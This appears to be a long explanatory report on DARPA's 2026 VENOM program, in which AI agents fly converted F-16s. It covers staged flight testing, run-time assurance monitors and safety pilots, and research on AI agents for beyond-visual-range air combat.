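At least one converted jet has certainly flown, and the Air Force's wording makes two or more likely. The evidence that all six have flown is weak, because it comes from one newspaper article and no official count supports it. Shephard reported in August that the team planned to progress from single-aircraft flights to tests with several aircraft, but that doesn't show how many jets have flown, since the team could have flown different jets one at a time.

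## June and July 2026: the first flights and the hand-over to an AI agent

On 26 June 2026, a test pilot named Stevens took off from Eglin in one of the converted F-16s. It is the only VENOM flight with a public date, which comes from captions to photographs the U.S. Air Force released with its July announcement. The June flights were meant to check the modified jet itself, and an AI agent first took control of a VENOM aircraft in July.

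Each step in the program's test sequence deals with one kind of fault before a later step makes it more dangerous or harder to trace. If an agent had been in control on the first flight and the jet had rolled the wrong way, engineers would have had to work out whether the cause was the agent, the kit or a wiring mistake.

### From simulated fights to real equipment

The simulations began in 2024. King reported that by April 2025 they had moved from one-on-one to two-on-two combat, both within and beyond visual range. With two aircraft on each side, an agent has to choose an opponent, keep track of the other one, and avoid colliding with its partner or chasing the same target.

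Major Trent McMullen of the 40th Flight Test Squadron told King that engineers can run one scenario 1,000 times and study how the agent's decisions vary. If each run lasted 300 seconds, the limit in the AlphaDogfight Trials, 1,000 runs would take about 83 hours in real time, or about eight hours in a simulator running ten times faster.

The repetition is useful because luck affects any single fight. If an agent wins a share p of n fights, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about

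1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an agent that wins 60 percent of its fights, the margin of error is 21 percentage points after 20 fights and 3 points after 1,000. After 1,000 fights, engineers can therefore tell that a new version winning 65 percent is probably better. They would need about 700 fights with each version to show this in the air.

Simulation keeps clearly incompetent agents out of the jet. It can also expose rare mistakes if the simulator can reproduce the conditions that cause them, but a thousand runs without a mistake don't guarantee that the next flight will have none. The USAF Test Pilot School's *RFA #1*, a call for research partners, describes a "critical need" for better ways to test AI-controlled aircraft, because their control systems are non-deterministic. Two fights that start in nearly the same way can end differently. Lockheed Martin's agent had lost simulated fights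 because of rounding differences of one part in a million, and the starting conditions of any two real flights differ by more than that.

The next step was software-in-the-loop testing, in which engineers check that the agent and the aircraft's systems exchange data correctly. A trivial fault in this exchange can be dangerous even when the agent and the instruments each work correctly. Suppose an agent is built to take altitude in feet but receives it from the altimeter in meters. When the jet is at 4,000 meters, or about 13,100 feet, the agent would treat its altitude as 4,000 feet. If the agent had been trained to stay above 10,000 feet, it would pull up hard for no reason.

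Hardware-in-the-loop tests then brought in an F-16 flight simulator. Their main purpose, according to King, was to confirm that the agent could not exceed its limits "regardless of the commands given to it". The simplest protection is a clamp:

command sent = max(lowest allowed, min(command requested, highest allowed))

If the highest load allowed is 7 g and the agent requests 12 g, the jet receives a command for 7 g. The F-16's flight control computer already limits human pilots' commands in roughly this way.

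The pilot's limits are harder to specify. Whether a pilot loses consciousness in a turn depends on the g-load, how long it lasts, how fast it builds, and whether the pilot has tensed their muscles in time. A pilot supervising an agent may not know when a hard turn is coming, so a load that would be safe for them at the controls could be too much. One remedy would be to limit how fast the agent can increase the g-load it commands. At a limit of 2 g per second, going from 1 g to 6 g would take at least 2.5 seconds, which would give the pilot time to brace but make the agent slower in a dogfight. The Air Force has not published the limits it chose.

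Clamping each command doesn't protect the jet from the ground. If a jet dives at an angle γ and then pulls out at a steady speed v and load factor n, the height it loses before leveling off is

(v² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

A jet diving at 60 degrees and 246 meters a second (550 miles an hour) needs about 730 meters of height to pull out at 5 g. At 600 meters above the ground, it may be within every limit on speed, angle and load, but a 5 g pull-out can no longer save it. A 9 g pull-out would need about 370 meters and would save the jet, if the pilot could stand it. This kind of protection therefore has to account for where the jet is heading as well as its current speed, angle and load.

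### A monitor that can overrule the agent

Engineers call the general method run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces it with an incident over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, shouted over the radio three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the jet level and pulled it up. The jet was then less than 3,000 feet above the ground and, at the rate it had been falling, roughly three seconds from impact.

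Auto GCAS compares the jet's path with the terrain and intervenes only when it predicts a collision. The same logic works whether a student, an expert or a neural network is flying. More generally, a primary controller proposes a command, and a separate, simpler monitor passes or changes it. Hobbs and colleagues write the monitor as a function that takes the aircraft's state x and the desired command u_des and returns the actual command u_act. u_act must first keep the aircraft safe, and then stay as close to u_des as possible.

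The crudest monitor is a switch:

- If a backup maneuver could still save the jet after the desired command, u_act = u_des.
- Otherwise, u_act is the command for the backup maneuver.

A gentler monitor substitutes the nearest safe command. If the agent requests 7 g and the safe limit is 5 g, the jet pulls 5 g rather than performing a full escape maneuver. The software that Singletary and colleagues flew on the X-62A, where a human made the requests, instead blends the requested command with the escape command.

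All of these designs depend on knowing whether an escape is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, the states that break no rule now, from the safe set, the states from which the system can keep obeying the rules. A car moving at 100 miles an hour toward a wall two feet away is in the constraint set but not in the safe set. The same is true of the jet at 600 meters if its backup maneuver is a 5 g pull-out.

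Mapping the whole safe set of a fighter in advance would take far too much computation. The software that Singletary and colleagues tested needs to predict only the next T seconds of an escape. In full, its margin is the smaller of two numbers:

margin = min(smallest distance to any limit during those T seconds, distance inside the recovery condition at time T)

The recovery condition is one that the jet can hold indefinitely, such as level flight at a safe height. Without the second number, the software might approve an escape that is safe for ten seconds but then flies the jet into a hillside. As long as the margin is not negative, the jet has at least one safe escape, whatever the agent did beforehand.

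Engineers can then verify the monitor and its backup maneuver once, instead of verifying every new agent. Proving each agent safe through flight tests alone would be nearly impossible. Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation's standard for an "extremely improbable" failure, which is one in a billion flight hours. To show that rate with 95 percent confidence, testers would need to fly about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years of continuous flight by one jet. Military testers don't have to meet that standard, but a fleet of six couldn't fly enough hours to show that an agent met even much weaker ones.

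The X-62A had a switching monitor. Its "safety trips" track more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, and disengage the experimental software when the jet approaches one. Engineers had proved the system in the late 1990s and did not change it when they upgraded the aircraft for AI. Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, said that all these flight tests had therefore counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

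A standard F-16 doesn't have that system, so the VENOM team needed a substitute, which would lack the original's two decades of use. The "autonomous safety box" that the Air Force's chief scientist described before the jets arrived may be that substitute. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force has explained how the box triggers an intervention, or whether Auto GCAS is active on these aircraft. Run-time assurance is the most likely method because it fits King's description of the limits, but this is an inference.

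Any monitor depends on accurate predictions. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds if the real aircraft departs significantly from the model. A faulty sensor could also cause the monitor to allow a fatal command. Other aircraft are a particular problem because the monitor can simulate its own jet's escape but cannot predict what another pilot will do. It must either assume the worst, and interrupt many harmless passes, or assume that the other pilot will follow the rules. The monitor also does not stop the agent from losing a fight.

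### First the jet, then the agent

Months of work on the ground followed the simulator tests. The Air Force says its testers verified, among other things, the kit, the recording instruments, the maintenance checks and the jet's overall airworthiness, and it singles out the engines. The engines matter because the new auto-throttle lets software cut the power of a single-engine jet, which could kill the pilot just after takeoff.

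Ground tests can't reproduce the forces of flight, so in June pilots checked that the modified aircraft worked safely in the air. Presumably they also checked that a pilot could always take back control, since the July flights depended on it.

In July, the team let an AI agent take over after takeoff. Svan does not report who landed the aircraft, but it was probably the pilot, as the Air Force had planned.

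### The safety pilot's job

The Air Force describes the test pilot as "solo". The pilot of a VENOM jet has to watch the agent, fuel, airspace and other traffic, make sure the test meets its objectives, and be ready to take over, because there is no second person to manage the agent as there was on the X-62A. Engineers on the ground probably help by radio and data link, as is usual in flight testing, though neither announcement mentions them.

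Noticing that something is wrong is harder for the safety pilot than flipping the switch, because a mistaken hard turn begins much like a correct one. If the agent rolls and pulls toward the ground, it may be diving for speed, as a good human pilot might, or it may have misread its altitude. The safety pilot also needs the discipline not to interfere with a recovery that is working, since it can look like a failure at first. Gray said of the X-62A's safety trips that "things still look like they're going bad initially".

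A high altitude floor does more for safety than a pilot's quick reactions. In the 60-degree dive described above, the jet descends about 213 meters every second. If the pilot takes three seconds to notice the fault, make a decision and regain control, the jet falls 640 meters before the pull-out begins and about 1,370 meters in all. If the dive started at a floor of 10,000 feet, like the one on Frank Kendall's flight in the X-62A, over ground near sea level, the pilot would have almost 11 seconds to react.

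There may be no such reserve near another aircraft. In ACE's nose-to-nose passes, the two jets came within about a second of colliding, which is too little time for anyone to recognize a mistake and correct it. The testers have to rely instead on wide margins, agreed rules and the other pilot.

At 5 g, even turning to look at another aircraft takes effort. A pilot who passes out, like the student over Arizona, cannot reach the switch, so the automatic protection has to work without the pilot's help. The pilot is there for the faults that no monitor can detect, such as an agent flying safely toward the wrong aircraft.

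A cautious pilot will also take over when nothing is wrong. Suppose that an agent does something dangerous in one run out of 200, and that the pilot always catches it but also stops 5 percent of the harmless runs. In 1,000 runs, the pilot would take over five times when it was necessary and about 50 times when it wasn't. The unnecessary takeovers are reasonable for the sake of safety, but each one cuts short a run that the engineers wanted to study. If the Air Force ever published a simple count of interventions, a high number could reflect either a poor agent or a careful pilot.

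### Two kinds of testers

At Eglin, the 40th Flight Test Squadron does developmental testing and the 85th Test and Evaluation Squadron does operational testing. These jobs roughly correspond to what Hobbs and colleagues call verification ("Did we build the system right?") and validation ("Did we build the right system?").

At Eglin, the two squadrons work on these questions together instead of one after the other. Lieutenant Colonel Jeremy Castor, who led VENOM's operational testing, told King that working and flying from the same place reduces the "stove piping of knowledge", in which each group keeps its lessons to itself. Working together probably matters more for a learned agent than for a new radio, because an agent can respect every safety limit and still adopt a tactic that would leave its human wingman exposed. If operational pilots see that tactic only at the end, the developers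 may have to change the rewards and repeat weeks of training.

For this reason, the operators are involved before any flight. Brewer and King wrote in 2024 that the operators would give the developers feedback during modeling and simulation, and after flights. Lieutenant Colonel Joe Gagnon, then commander of the 85th, called the aim "speed-to-ramp", by which he meant getting Collaborative Combat Aircraft flying as fast as is safe.

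The drawback of this arrangement is that two years of shared work may make it harder for the operational testers to tell the developers that a working system is not worth having. Operational testers are useful partly because they are outsiders who can say so. There is little evidence yet of whether this will happen, because the 40th did most of the early flying. By mid-July, the Air Force had much more evidence about whether the system worked than about whether a combat squadron would want it.

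### What DARPA and the Air Force left out

The July announcements establish that modified F-16s flew in June, that an agent then controlled an F-16 in the air, and that pilots were on board. They contain almost none of the details needed to judge the agent. Kohler and others had more to report about the X-62A:

| Detail | X-62A under ACE, 2022–2023 | VENOM, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test flights | 21 | More than one, number not given |
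| Maneuvers | Defensive, offensive and nose-to-nose dogfighting | Not given |
| Opponent | Simulated jets, then a crewed F-16 | None mentioned |
| Developers of the agents | Four named for the first flights | Not given |
| Pilot's use of the safety switch | None during the dogfights | Not given |
| Automatic disengagements | Not given | Not given |
| Results of fights | Withheld | No fights mentioned |

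The silence is not in itself a sign of trouble, since the engineers may not have finished analyzing the data. DARPA announced the VENOM flights at most 16 days after the first one under an agent's control, whereas it took seven months to disclose the X-62A's dogfights with a crewed jet. The Air Force called the July tests "successful" but did not say what would have counted as a failure.

The largest gap in the public information concerns the agent itself. DARPA's text refers to "an artificial intelligence (AI) agent" but a photo caption refers to "AI models", so there may have been one agent or several. Neither organization says whether machine learning produced the software. The announcements would fit a program that held altitude and made gentle turns on command as well as they would fit one trained to dogfight. Shephard describes the work so far as "baseline single-aircraft flights",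 which suggests something closer to the simpler program. That would be normal, since test teams usually start with easy maneuvers and add difficult ones as they gain confidence.

It is also unclear whether the agent used the jet's own sensors. Brigadier General James Valpiani said that the team had "automated flight controls and sensors", which describes the kit's capabilities and not necessarily its use in July. Ryan named the kind of sensor the X-62A used in its intercepts and the target, a T-38. No comparable account exists for VENOM, although access to real sensors was the main reason for converting ordinary F-16s.

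### "Historic" and "operational fleet"

DARPA called the flights a "historic" milestone that demonstrates "scalable AI development capabilities for the operational fleet". They appear to be the first in which an AI agent flew a converted standard F-16 instead of the X-62A. "Historic" would be wrong for software flying an F-16, because the Air Force had already done that in Have Raider II, and its QF-16 target drones fly with nobody aboard. It doesn't fit AI dogfighting either, since ACE's agents had fought a crewed jet almost three years earlier, and by September 2026 Aviation Week was calling such mock fights routine.

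DARPA had long wanted more than one aircraft. Its notice to contractors, *Air Combat Evolution (ACE) Full-Scale Aircraft TA-4* (2022), appeared ten months before any AI agent flew the X-62A. It included an option for additional aircraft hardware and another for connecting software to the additional aircraft's mission systems, to serve ACE and "a wider range of autonomy development needs". According to HigherGov, a website that tracks government contracts, four bidders competed and DARPA committed an initial $7.5 million to the winner, with three-quarters of the work to take place in Fort Worth, Texas. The VENOM kit may have developed from the options in the 2022 notice, though neither DARPA nor the Air Force has confirmed it.

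Under the ACE notice, the contractor for full-scale aircraft had to provide jets that could run the algorithms, while teams in other parts of the program wrote them. The July milestone was progress on the aircraft side. Valpiani described it more precisely than his agency's headline did when he said that the flights "advance the infrastructure" for developing trusted autonomy. A better test aircraft should lead to better agents, but its first flights do not show that an agent fights better than before, let alone that one is ready for service.

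DARPA says the United States can convert "standard operational fleet aircraft" to use AI, but not that front-line squadrons are about to receive AI-flown F-16s. The six VENOM jets are about 0.6 percent of the Air Force's 1,017 F-16s, and neither DARPA nor the Air Force has announced plans to convert more. DARPA plans to move its agents to an uncrewed combat aircraft rather than to the rest of the F-16 fleet.

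"Scalable" is easier to defend if it refers to development, since six jets are clearly better for that than one. If it means that the Air Force could convert F-16s quickly and in large numbers, the evidence is missing. The time and cost of converting the sixth jet would be a much better guide than the roughly two years the first one took, but the Air Force has published neither.

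## August to December 2026: from dogfights to combat beyond visual range

The July flights showed that an AI agent could control a converted F-16. DARPA wants to use the VENOM jets to develop agents for a harder task, fighting opponents too far away for a pilot to see. *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2023) points out that even a fight that ends at close quarters usually begins at long range, and that this opening phase is often the most critical because it can give one side an advantage later.

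### What an agent can't see

If two jets fly straight at each other, each at 300 meters a second (about 670 miles an hour), the distance between them shrinks by 600 meters every second. A 60-kilometer gap would close in 100 seconds. If one jet's sensors lose the other for ten seconds, the jets get 6 kilometers closer in that time.

The opponent may also turn during those ten seconds. In a 5 g turn at that speed, it changes direction by about 9 degrees a second, so by the end it could be flying at right angles to its old course, more than 2 kilometers from where a straight path would have taken it. The positions it could reach by turning left or right are almost 4 kilometers apart. If the jets were 60 kilometers apart when the track was lost, those two positions are only about 4 degrees apart as seen from the searching jet, which is a small area for a radar to check. If the jets were 20 kilometers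 apart, the angle is about 15 degrees, and an opponent that kept straight on is by then 23 seconds away.

An opponent can make that turn to hide from radar, a maneuver pilots call notching. Fighter radars pick out moving aircraft by the Doppler shift, the change in an echo's frequency when the aircraft is approaching or receding. An aircraft crossing at right angles to the radar beam does neither, so its echo resembles that of the ground below, and the radar may discard both. When a track disappears, an agent therefore has to consider whether the sensor has failed or the opponent is hiding.

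Radar can also misjudge a target's distance or speed while still tracking it. Search traces this problem to the radar's pulse rate. If the radar sends f pulses a second, an echo from farther away than c/2f (where c is the speed of light) arrives after the next pulse has left, and the radar can't tell which pulse produced it. Speed is ambiguous too, because measured speeds repeat at intervals of λf/2, where λ is the wavelength. At 10,000 pulses a second and a wavelength of 3 centimeters, measured distances repeat every 15 kilometers and speeds every 150 meters a second, so an aircraft 62 kilometers away could appear to be 2 kilometers away. Sending fewer pulses a second makes distance less ambiguous but speed more so. Radars get around this by switching between several pulse rates and comparing the results, which takes time.

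The agent may not know exactly where its own aircraft is, either. Search notes that if an enemy blocks GPS, a jet has to rely on inertial navigation, which can drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. At that rate, the error after half an hour is about 740 meters. If two jets share a target's position, errors in both jets' own positions affect its accuracy.

Researchers describe such a task as a partially observable Markov decision process. The agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials received the state of the fight directly. Here the agent receives only an observation o, and has to work out how probable each possible state is. After it takes an action a, the new probability of a state s′ is

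b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts how the situation should have changed since the last observation. The factor O(o | s′) then corrects this prediction according to how probable the current sensor readings would be in each state. A trained neural network doesn't have to calculate this explicitly, but it has to learn something that serves the same purpose.

Consider a radar warning receiver, which Search says can raise false alarms. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a missile is coming toward it. The receiver detects 95 percent of real missiles but also gives a warning 10 percent of the time when there is none. After a warning, the probability of a missile is

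(0.95 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 1/3

Two out of three such warnings are false, so an agent that retreats at every one would usually abandon its attack unnecessarily. But if it ignored them all, it would fly on toward a missile a third of the time. An opponent who can trigger false warnings makes this worse by changing the 10 percent figure without the agent detecting it.

### Decisions that pay off much later

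A long-range missile takes longer to reach its target than gunfire, which hits almost at once. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026), a paper on an open-source simulator, reports that a simulated AIM-120 missile took 28 or 36 seconds, depending on how it steered, to reach an F-16 about 30 kilometers away, even though the F-16 flew straight. The launching jet often has to help guide the missile until the missile's seeker takes over, so it must keep tracking an opponent who may be firing back. The agent also can't recall a missile after launching it, and a fighter carries only a few.

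Long delays are awkward for reinforcement learning, which gives less weight to later rewards. Lockheed Martin's specialists in the AlphaDogfight Trials made fifty decisions a second and used a discount factor of 0.99. With those settings, a hit 28 seconds after launch would count for less than a millionth of an immediate one, so the agent would have almost no reason to launch. Sun and Tan's agents decide only once every 0.4 seconds, so with the same discount factor the hit would keep about half its value. That is one reason to have a long-range agent choose headings and heights and leave the stick movements to a conventional flight controller.

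Coordination adds a different difficulty. If four agents each pick one of four opponents at random, they will leave at least one opponent untargeted about 91 percent of the time, because only 24 of the 256 possible combinations cover all four. The agents can do much better by telling each other which targets they have picked, but an enemy may jam the data link, so each agent must also be able to act sensibly without hearing from the others.

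### The AIR program

DARPA invited bids for its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements program on 21 November 2022, less than three weeks before an AI agent first flew the X-62A. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022), the agency wanted agents for both offensive and defensive missions against enemy aircraft, to be demonstrated first on F-16s. Inside Defense described a four-year program with several contracts. Trimble, in *DARPA Moves Autonomous Air Combat To Beyond Visual Range*, put the program's value at $70 million.

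DARPA divides the research into building models and developing agents. The models have to be fast and accurate, give reliable estimates of their own uncertainty, and improve automatically as more data arrives. These aims conflict because a detailed radar simulation may be too slow for an agent that needs millions of practice fights, while an agent trained on a crude one may learn tactics that fail against real equipment. A common solution is to train a neural network to imitate the slow simulation. If the network also estimates its own error, for example by placing an opponent at 40 kilometers, give or take 5, an agent can learn tactics that work anywhere in that range.

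BAE Systems announced a $4 million contract for the program's first phase in *Artificial Intelligence Reinforcement (AIR) program to advance autonomous air combat* (2024). The company is to use machine learning to build models of existing sensors, electronic warfare systems and weapons, according to Design Development Today's *BAE Systems Lands $4M DARPA Contract for Tactical Autonomy Program*.

DARPA wants the agents to use what it calls "distributed" tactical execution, in which the aircraft share decisions instead of waiting for one central computer. It plans to combine several kinds of algorithm with feedback from human experts. EpiSci and PhysicsAI, which both competed in the AlphaDogfight Trials and supplied agents for the X-62A, became the program's first confirmed contractors in June 2024. Trimble reported in *EpiSci/PhysicsAI Named First Winner Of DARPA Air Autonomy Program* that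 they were to develop software for fights with several aircraft on each side. Their software may have flown in the VENOM jets, but DARPA declined to tell Aerospace America who developed the agents.

Aerospace America found in budget documents that DARPA had invested more than $132 million in AIR by July 2026, almost twice the figure reported at the program's launch. The program may have grown, or the two figures may cover different things. The magazine also reports that DARPA spent just over three years developing and installing the VENOM Autonomy Kit while training agents in simulation.

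Brigadier General James Valpiani, then AIR's program manager, told Aerospace America how the flights should progress once the agents have shown that they can handle basic flying:

1. Dogfights, which pilots call basic fighter maneuvers.
2. One-against-one fights at growing distances, at first within visual range and then beyond it.
3. Two-against-two fights, in which each agent has to communicate with a wingman, stay clear of it and divide the targets.
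4. Four-against-four fights.

At some point, the agents will also face electronic warfare and use simulated missiles. This progression is close to how the Air Force trains pilots, and Valpiani said that new pilots need perhaps one to two years to become proficient at four against four. The order makes sense for software too, because a fault that appears only when a wingman joins is probably related to the wingman. But VENOM has six jets and a four-against-four fight needs eight, so other aircraft or simulated opponents will have to fill at least two of the places.

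### Learning against a changing set of opponents

Much of the detailed public research on machine learning for this kind of combat uses simulation. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, Li, Liu and Gao (2026) trained agents for two-against-two fights in an area 200 kilometers long and 100 wide. Each aircraft carried four missiles, and a fight could last up to 15 minutes.

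Each agent received 19 numbers: eight about its own aircraft, six about the nearest enemy and five about the nearest incoming missile. It received nothing about the second enemy or its wingman, so it could not tell whether its wingman had already fired at the same target. The agents' information was limited mainly by these omissions. Li and colleagues describe no radar errors, lost tracks or decoys, so their agents had an easier task than the one DARPA has set.

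An agent could choose among ten actions, such as turning, climbing, notching or launching a missile. Its reward had three parts:

- a result of +1,000 for a win or −1,000 for a loss, with a weight of 0.3
- a reward for pointing at a nearby enemy, (1 − θ/π) × e^(−d/D), with a weight of 0.4, where θ is the angle between the aircraft's path and the enemy, d the distance and D a fixed distance scale
- a penalty for having a missile close by, −e^(−m/M), with a weight of 0.3, where m is the missile's distance and M a safety distance

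The last two often conflict, because an agent that keeps pointing at its enemy is also flying toward the enemy's missile. The agent has to learn when to stop attacking and escape.

**Training with more information than the agent has.** The team built on an algorithm called multi-agent proximal policy optimization. Both aircraft use the same policy network, and each acts only on its own 19 numbers. During training, however, a separate critic network sees the whole battle and estimates how well it is going. An agent can thus learn from information it won't have in a fight. The algorithm changes the policy in small steps by maximizing the average of

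min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A measures how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. If ε is 0.2, a common setting, and an action went well, training gains nothing by raising that action's probability by more than 20 percent in one step. This limits how much one lucky missile shot can change the agent's tactics.

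Every 20 training fights, the software also made five randomly altered copies of the policy and tried each in ten fights. If the best copy scored clearly higher than the current policy, the software moved the policy's parameters part of the way toward the copy's. This was meant to find tactics that small, steady improvements might never reach.

The agent fought opponents from a pool that began with a single rule-based agent and grew to at most 50 policies. The software measured each opponent's difficulty by how often it beat the rule-based agent, and mostly chose opponents near a target difficulty. Each time the learning agent won more than half its test fights against the rule-based agent, the target rose by one percentage point, to a maximum of 80 percent.

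The agent's win rate settled at about 90 percent after some 1,000 of the 2,500 training fights. It also beat agents trained by four other methods, in 1,000 fights against each. But the agents had all trained against the same opponents, so the contests are weak evidence of how any of them would handle unfamiliar tactics. An agent can also win often by exploiting a single strategy, which is how Li and colleagues explain the frequent wins of a version they trained against opponents of fixed difficulty. They leave the step from simulation to real aircraft for future work.

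### Moving an agent from one aircraft to another

Sun and Tan tested something closer to VENOM's purpose, which is to develop software on an F-16 for use in other aircraft. Every 0.4 seconds, their agent chooses one of 15 heading changes, one of 15 altitude changes and one of 9 speed changes, and decides whether to fire. A conventional controller turns these changes into movements of the control surfaces and throttle. The simulator picks the target and the missile, so the agent doesn't learn to choose either.

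They trained one agent only on a simulated F-16 and another on five kinds of aircraft. Each then fought 960 one-against-one fights in every aircraft against a fixed, rule-based opponent. The table gives the percentage of fights won:

| Agent | Flight controller | F-16 | F-15 | F/A-18 | F-22 | F-4N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on F-16 | Matched to each aircraft | 53 | 47 | 22 | 80 | 32 |
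| Trained on F-16 | F-16's in every aircraft | 53 | 25 | 2 | 0 | 26 |
| Trained on all five | Matched to each aircraft | 66 | 53 | 34 | 77 | 47 |
| Scripted rules | Not stated | 32 | 4 | 11 | 44 | 9 |

The clearest result came from the F-22. An agent that had never flown one won 80 percent of its fights with a controller designed for the F-22, and none with the F-16's controller. The agent's tactics carried over only when the controller could translate them for the new aircraft. If real aircraft behave similarly, the Air Force could reuse much of an agent developed in VENOM but would have to build and test a controller for each type of jet.

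Practice on several aircraft also improved the agent's results in the F-16 itself, from 53 to 66 percent. Over 960 fights, luck in the fights would shift the results by only about three percentage points either way. Luck in training could shift them more. Sun and Tan could recover only the combined results and don't treat them as a comparison across repeated training runs.

The simulator is limited in many of the areas AIR is supposed to study. Its electronic warfare, communications, weather, countermeasures and hiding behind terrain are incomplete, and its radar and missile data are simplified versions of public figures. Sun and Tan trained pairs of aircraft for about 22.5 million steps and saw rewards rise, but they present this as a check that the software works, not as proof that the aircraft learned to cooperate. At 0.4 seconds a step, each run would amount to about 2,500 hours of simulated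 combat. Aerospace America reported that DARPA's agents trained for "thousands of hours", which is unremarkable by comparison unless the hours refer to computing time.

### April 2026: the X-62A follows an infrared sensor

The X-62A was already using a real sensor while VENOM's engineers were preparing for their first flights. On 4 August 2026, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin disclosed HAVE HEAT, a series of tests at Edwards in April. The X-62A carried Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod, an infrared search and track sensor that detects the heat of other aircraft. The pod tracked a T-38 training jet and passed its data to an AI agent, which steered the X-62A into position to intercept. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts under AI control in eight flights. The T-38 had a crew, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven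 X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

In the 2023 dogfights, the crewed F-16 continuously sent its position to the agent. When an agent relies on its own sensor instead, the way it flies affects what it can detect. If the jet turns too far, the target leaves the sensor's view, and the agent may make its next decision on old or missing data. Simulated target data can hide this problem if it keeps arriving regardless of how the jet maneuvers.

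Infrared sensors can help find stealthy aircraft, aren't affected by radio jamming, and give off no signal to warn the target, according to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*. Their main weakness is that a passive sensor measures the direction of a heat source but doesn't directly measure its distance. For example, an aircraft 20 kilometers away that crosses the view at 100 meters a second moves through the same angle each second as one 40 kilometers away at 200 meters a second.

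A second aircraft can resolve this by looking from another place. If two jets are a distance B apart, side by side, and the target is a much greater distance R ahead, an error of δ radians in one jet's bearing causes a range error of about

R²δ / B

With the jets 10 kilometers apart and the target 40 kilometers away, an error of 0.1 degrees shifts the estimated range by about 280 meters. At 80 kilometers, the same error shifts it by about 1,100 meters. Teams of aircraft that can share data could therefore use infrared sensors much better than a single jet can. Lockheed Martin doesn't explain how the agent on the X-62A judged distance.

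The tests were progress, but much simpler than combat. Neither Lockheed Martin nor the Air Force gives the distances, so it is unclear whether the intercepts began beyond visual range. They also don't report whether the T-38 tried to escape or how many intercepts the agent attempted. Even if all 27 attempts succeeded, the method used earlier for Kendall's flight would still allow a failure rate of up to about 10 percent. An intercept ends when the jet reaches a good position, before the agent has to decide whether to fire or deal with an opponent who fires back.

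Lockheed Martin says it integrated the agents with the X-62A and finished ground tests in three months. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel program, HAVE HOLIDAYS, which installed an agent from another developer and tested stricter safety rules to keep the aircraft within limits its users set. The school next plans to add a radar, more computing power and modern data links. The radar would give an agent distances to compare with the infrared sensor's bearings.

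These flights make one of Valpiani's claims about VENOM look too strong. He told Aerospace America in July that all earlier combat autonomy research by DARPA and the Air Force had used "some kind of simulation" in place of what a human pilot experiences. But the X-62A had used live infrared data against a real aircraft three months earlier. He may have meant only that no earlier test had included a full set of combat sensors and communications on a standard jet, or he may have been unable to discuss tests the Air Force had not yet disclosed.

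Even earlier, between 28 May and 3 June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the defense company Helsing had done something similar, flying a Gripen E fighter under the control of Helsing's agent, Centaur. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that by the third flight, the Gripen E was facing a crewed Gripen D beyond visual range. According to Breaking Defense, the agent used sensor data to track its opponent and told the pilot when to fire. Airframer adds that a safety pilot stood by and that the third flight varied the jets' speeds, angles and starting positions. Judging by the published details, Saab's campaign came closer to a long-range fight than HAVE HEAT did, though it too involved only one aircraft on each side.

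Some testing at Eglin had already moved beyond one-against-one scenarios. In Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness*, McMullen describes a two-against-two scenario beyond visual range, in which an F-15E and an F-16 worked with two XQ-58 drones under autonomous control. Testers mainly wanted to find out how much a pilot can manage while directing other aircraft, and they produced recommendations for cockpit displays. VENOM's engineers can use that experience, but the exercise doesn't show that the agents could win such a fight.

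### VENOM after the July flights

Valpiani left DARPA at the end of July 2026, just as flight tests were beginning, and Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Highland took over AIR. Terry Wilson of the Air Force Research Laboratory stayed on as deputy for both AIR and VENOM, and Highland kept to Valpiani's plan. In Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*, Highland described the move from single aircraft to several as the "planned evolution" of the work.

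In September, Aviation Week still described combat beyond visual range as DARPA's next step. As of early December 2026, there is no known public report of a VENOM jet fighting at long range or flying in a team under AI control, or of an accident or other setback. But the Air Force took more than three months to disclose the X-62A's intercepts, so the VENOM agents could have flown many times at Eglin since July without any announcement.

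The schedule may leave little room for delay. If tests with several aircraft begin one to two years after the July flights, they will start between mid-2027 and mid-2028. AIR, a four-year program, would end in mid-2028 if it began around the time of its first confirmed contracts in mid-2024, and sooner if it began earlier. Unless DARPA extends the program, a delay of even a few months could then prevent the four-against-four fights, which come last and depend on everything before them. Valpiani expects the agents to move to the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft when the program ends. Without those last tests, they would arrive with little experience of fighting as a team in real aircraft.

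## 2025–2026: the uncrewed combat aircraft the tests are meant to serve

The Air Force began flying its new uncrewed combat aircraft before VENOM was ready. General Atomics' prototype first flew in August 2025, ten months before the first converted F-16, and Anduril's followed on 31 October. By early December 2026, the Air Force had ordered both designs into production, and four prototypes had crossed the country to join a large exercise in Florida.

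### Why the Air Force wants them

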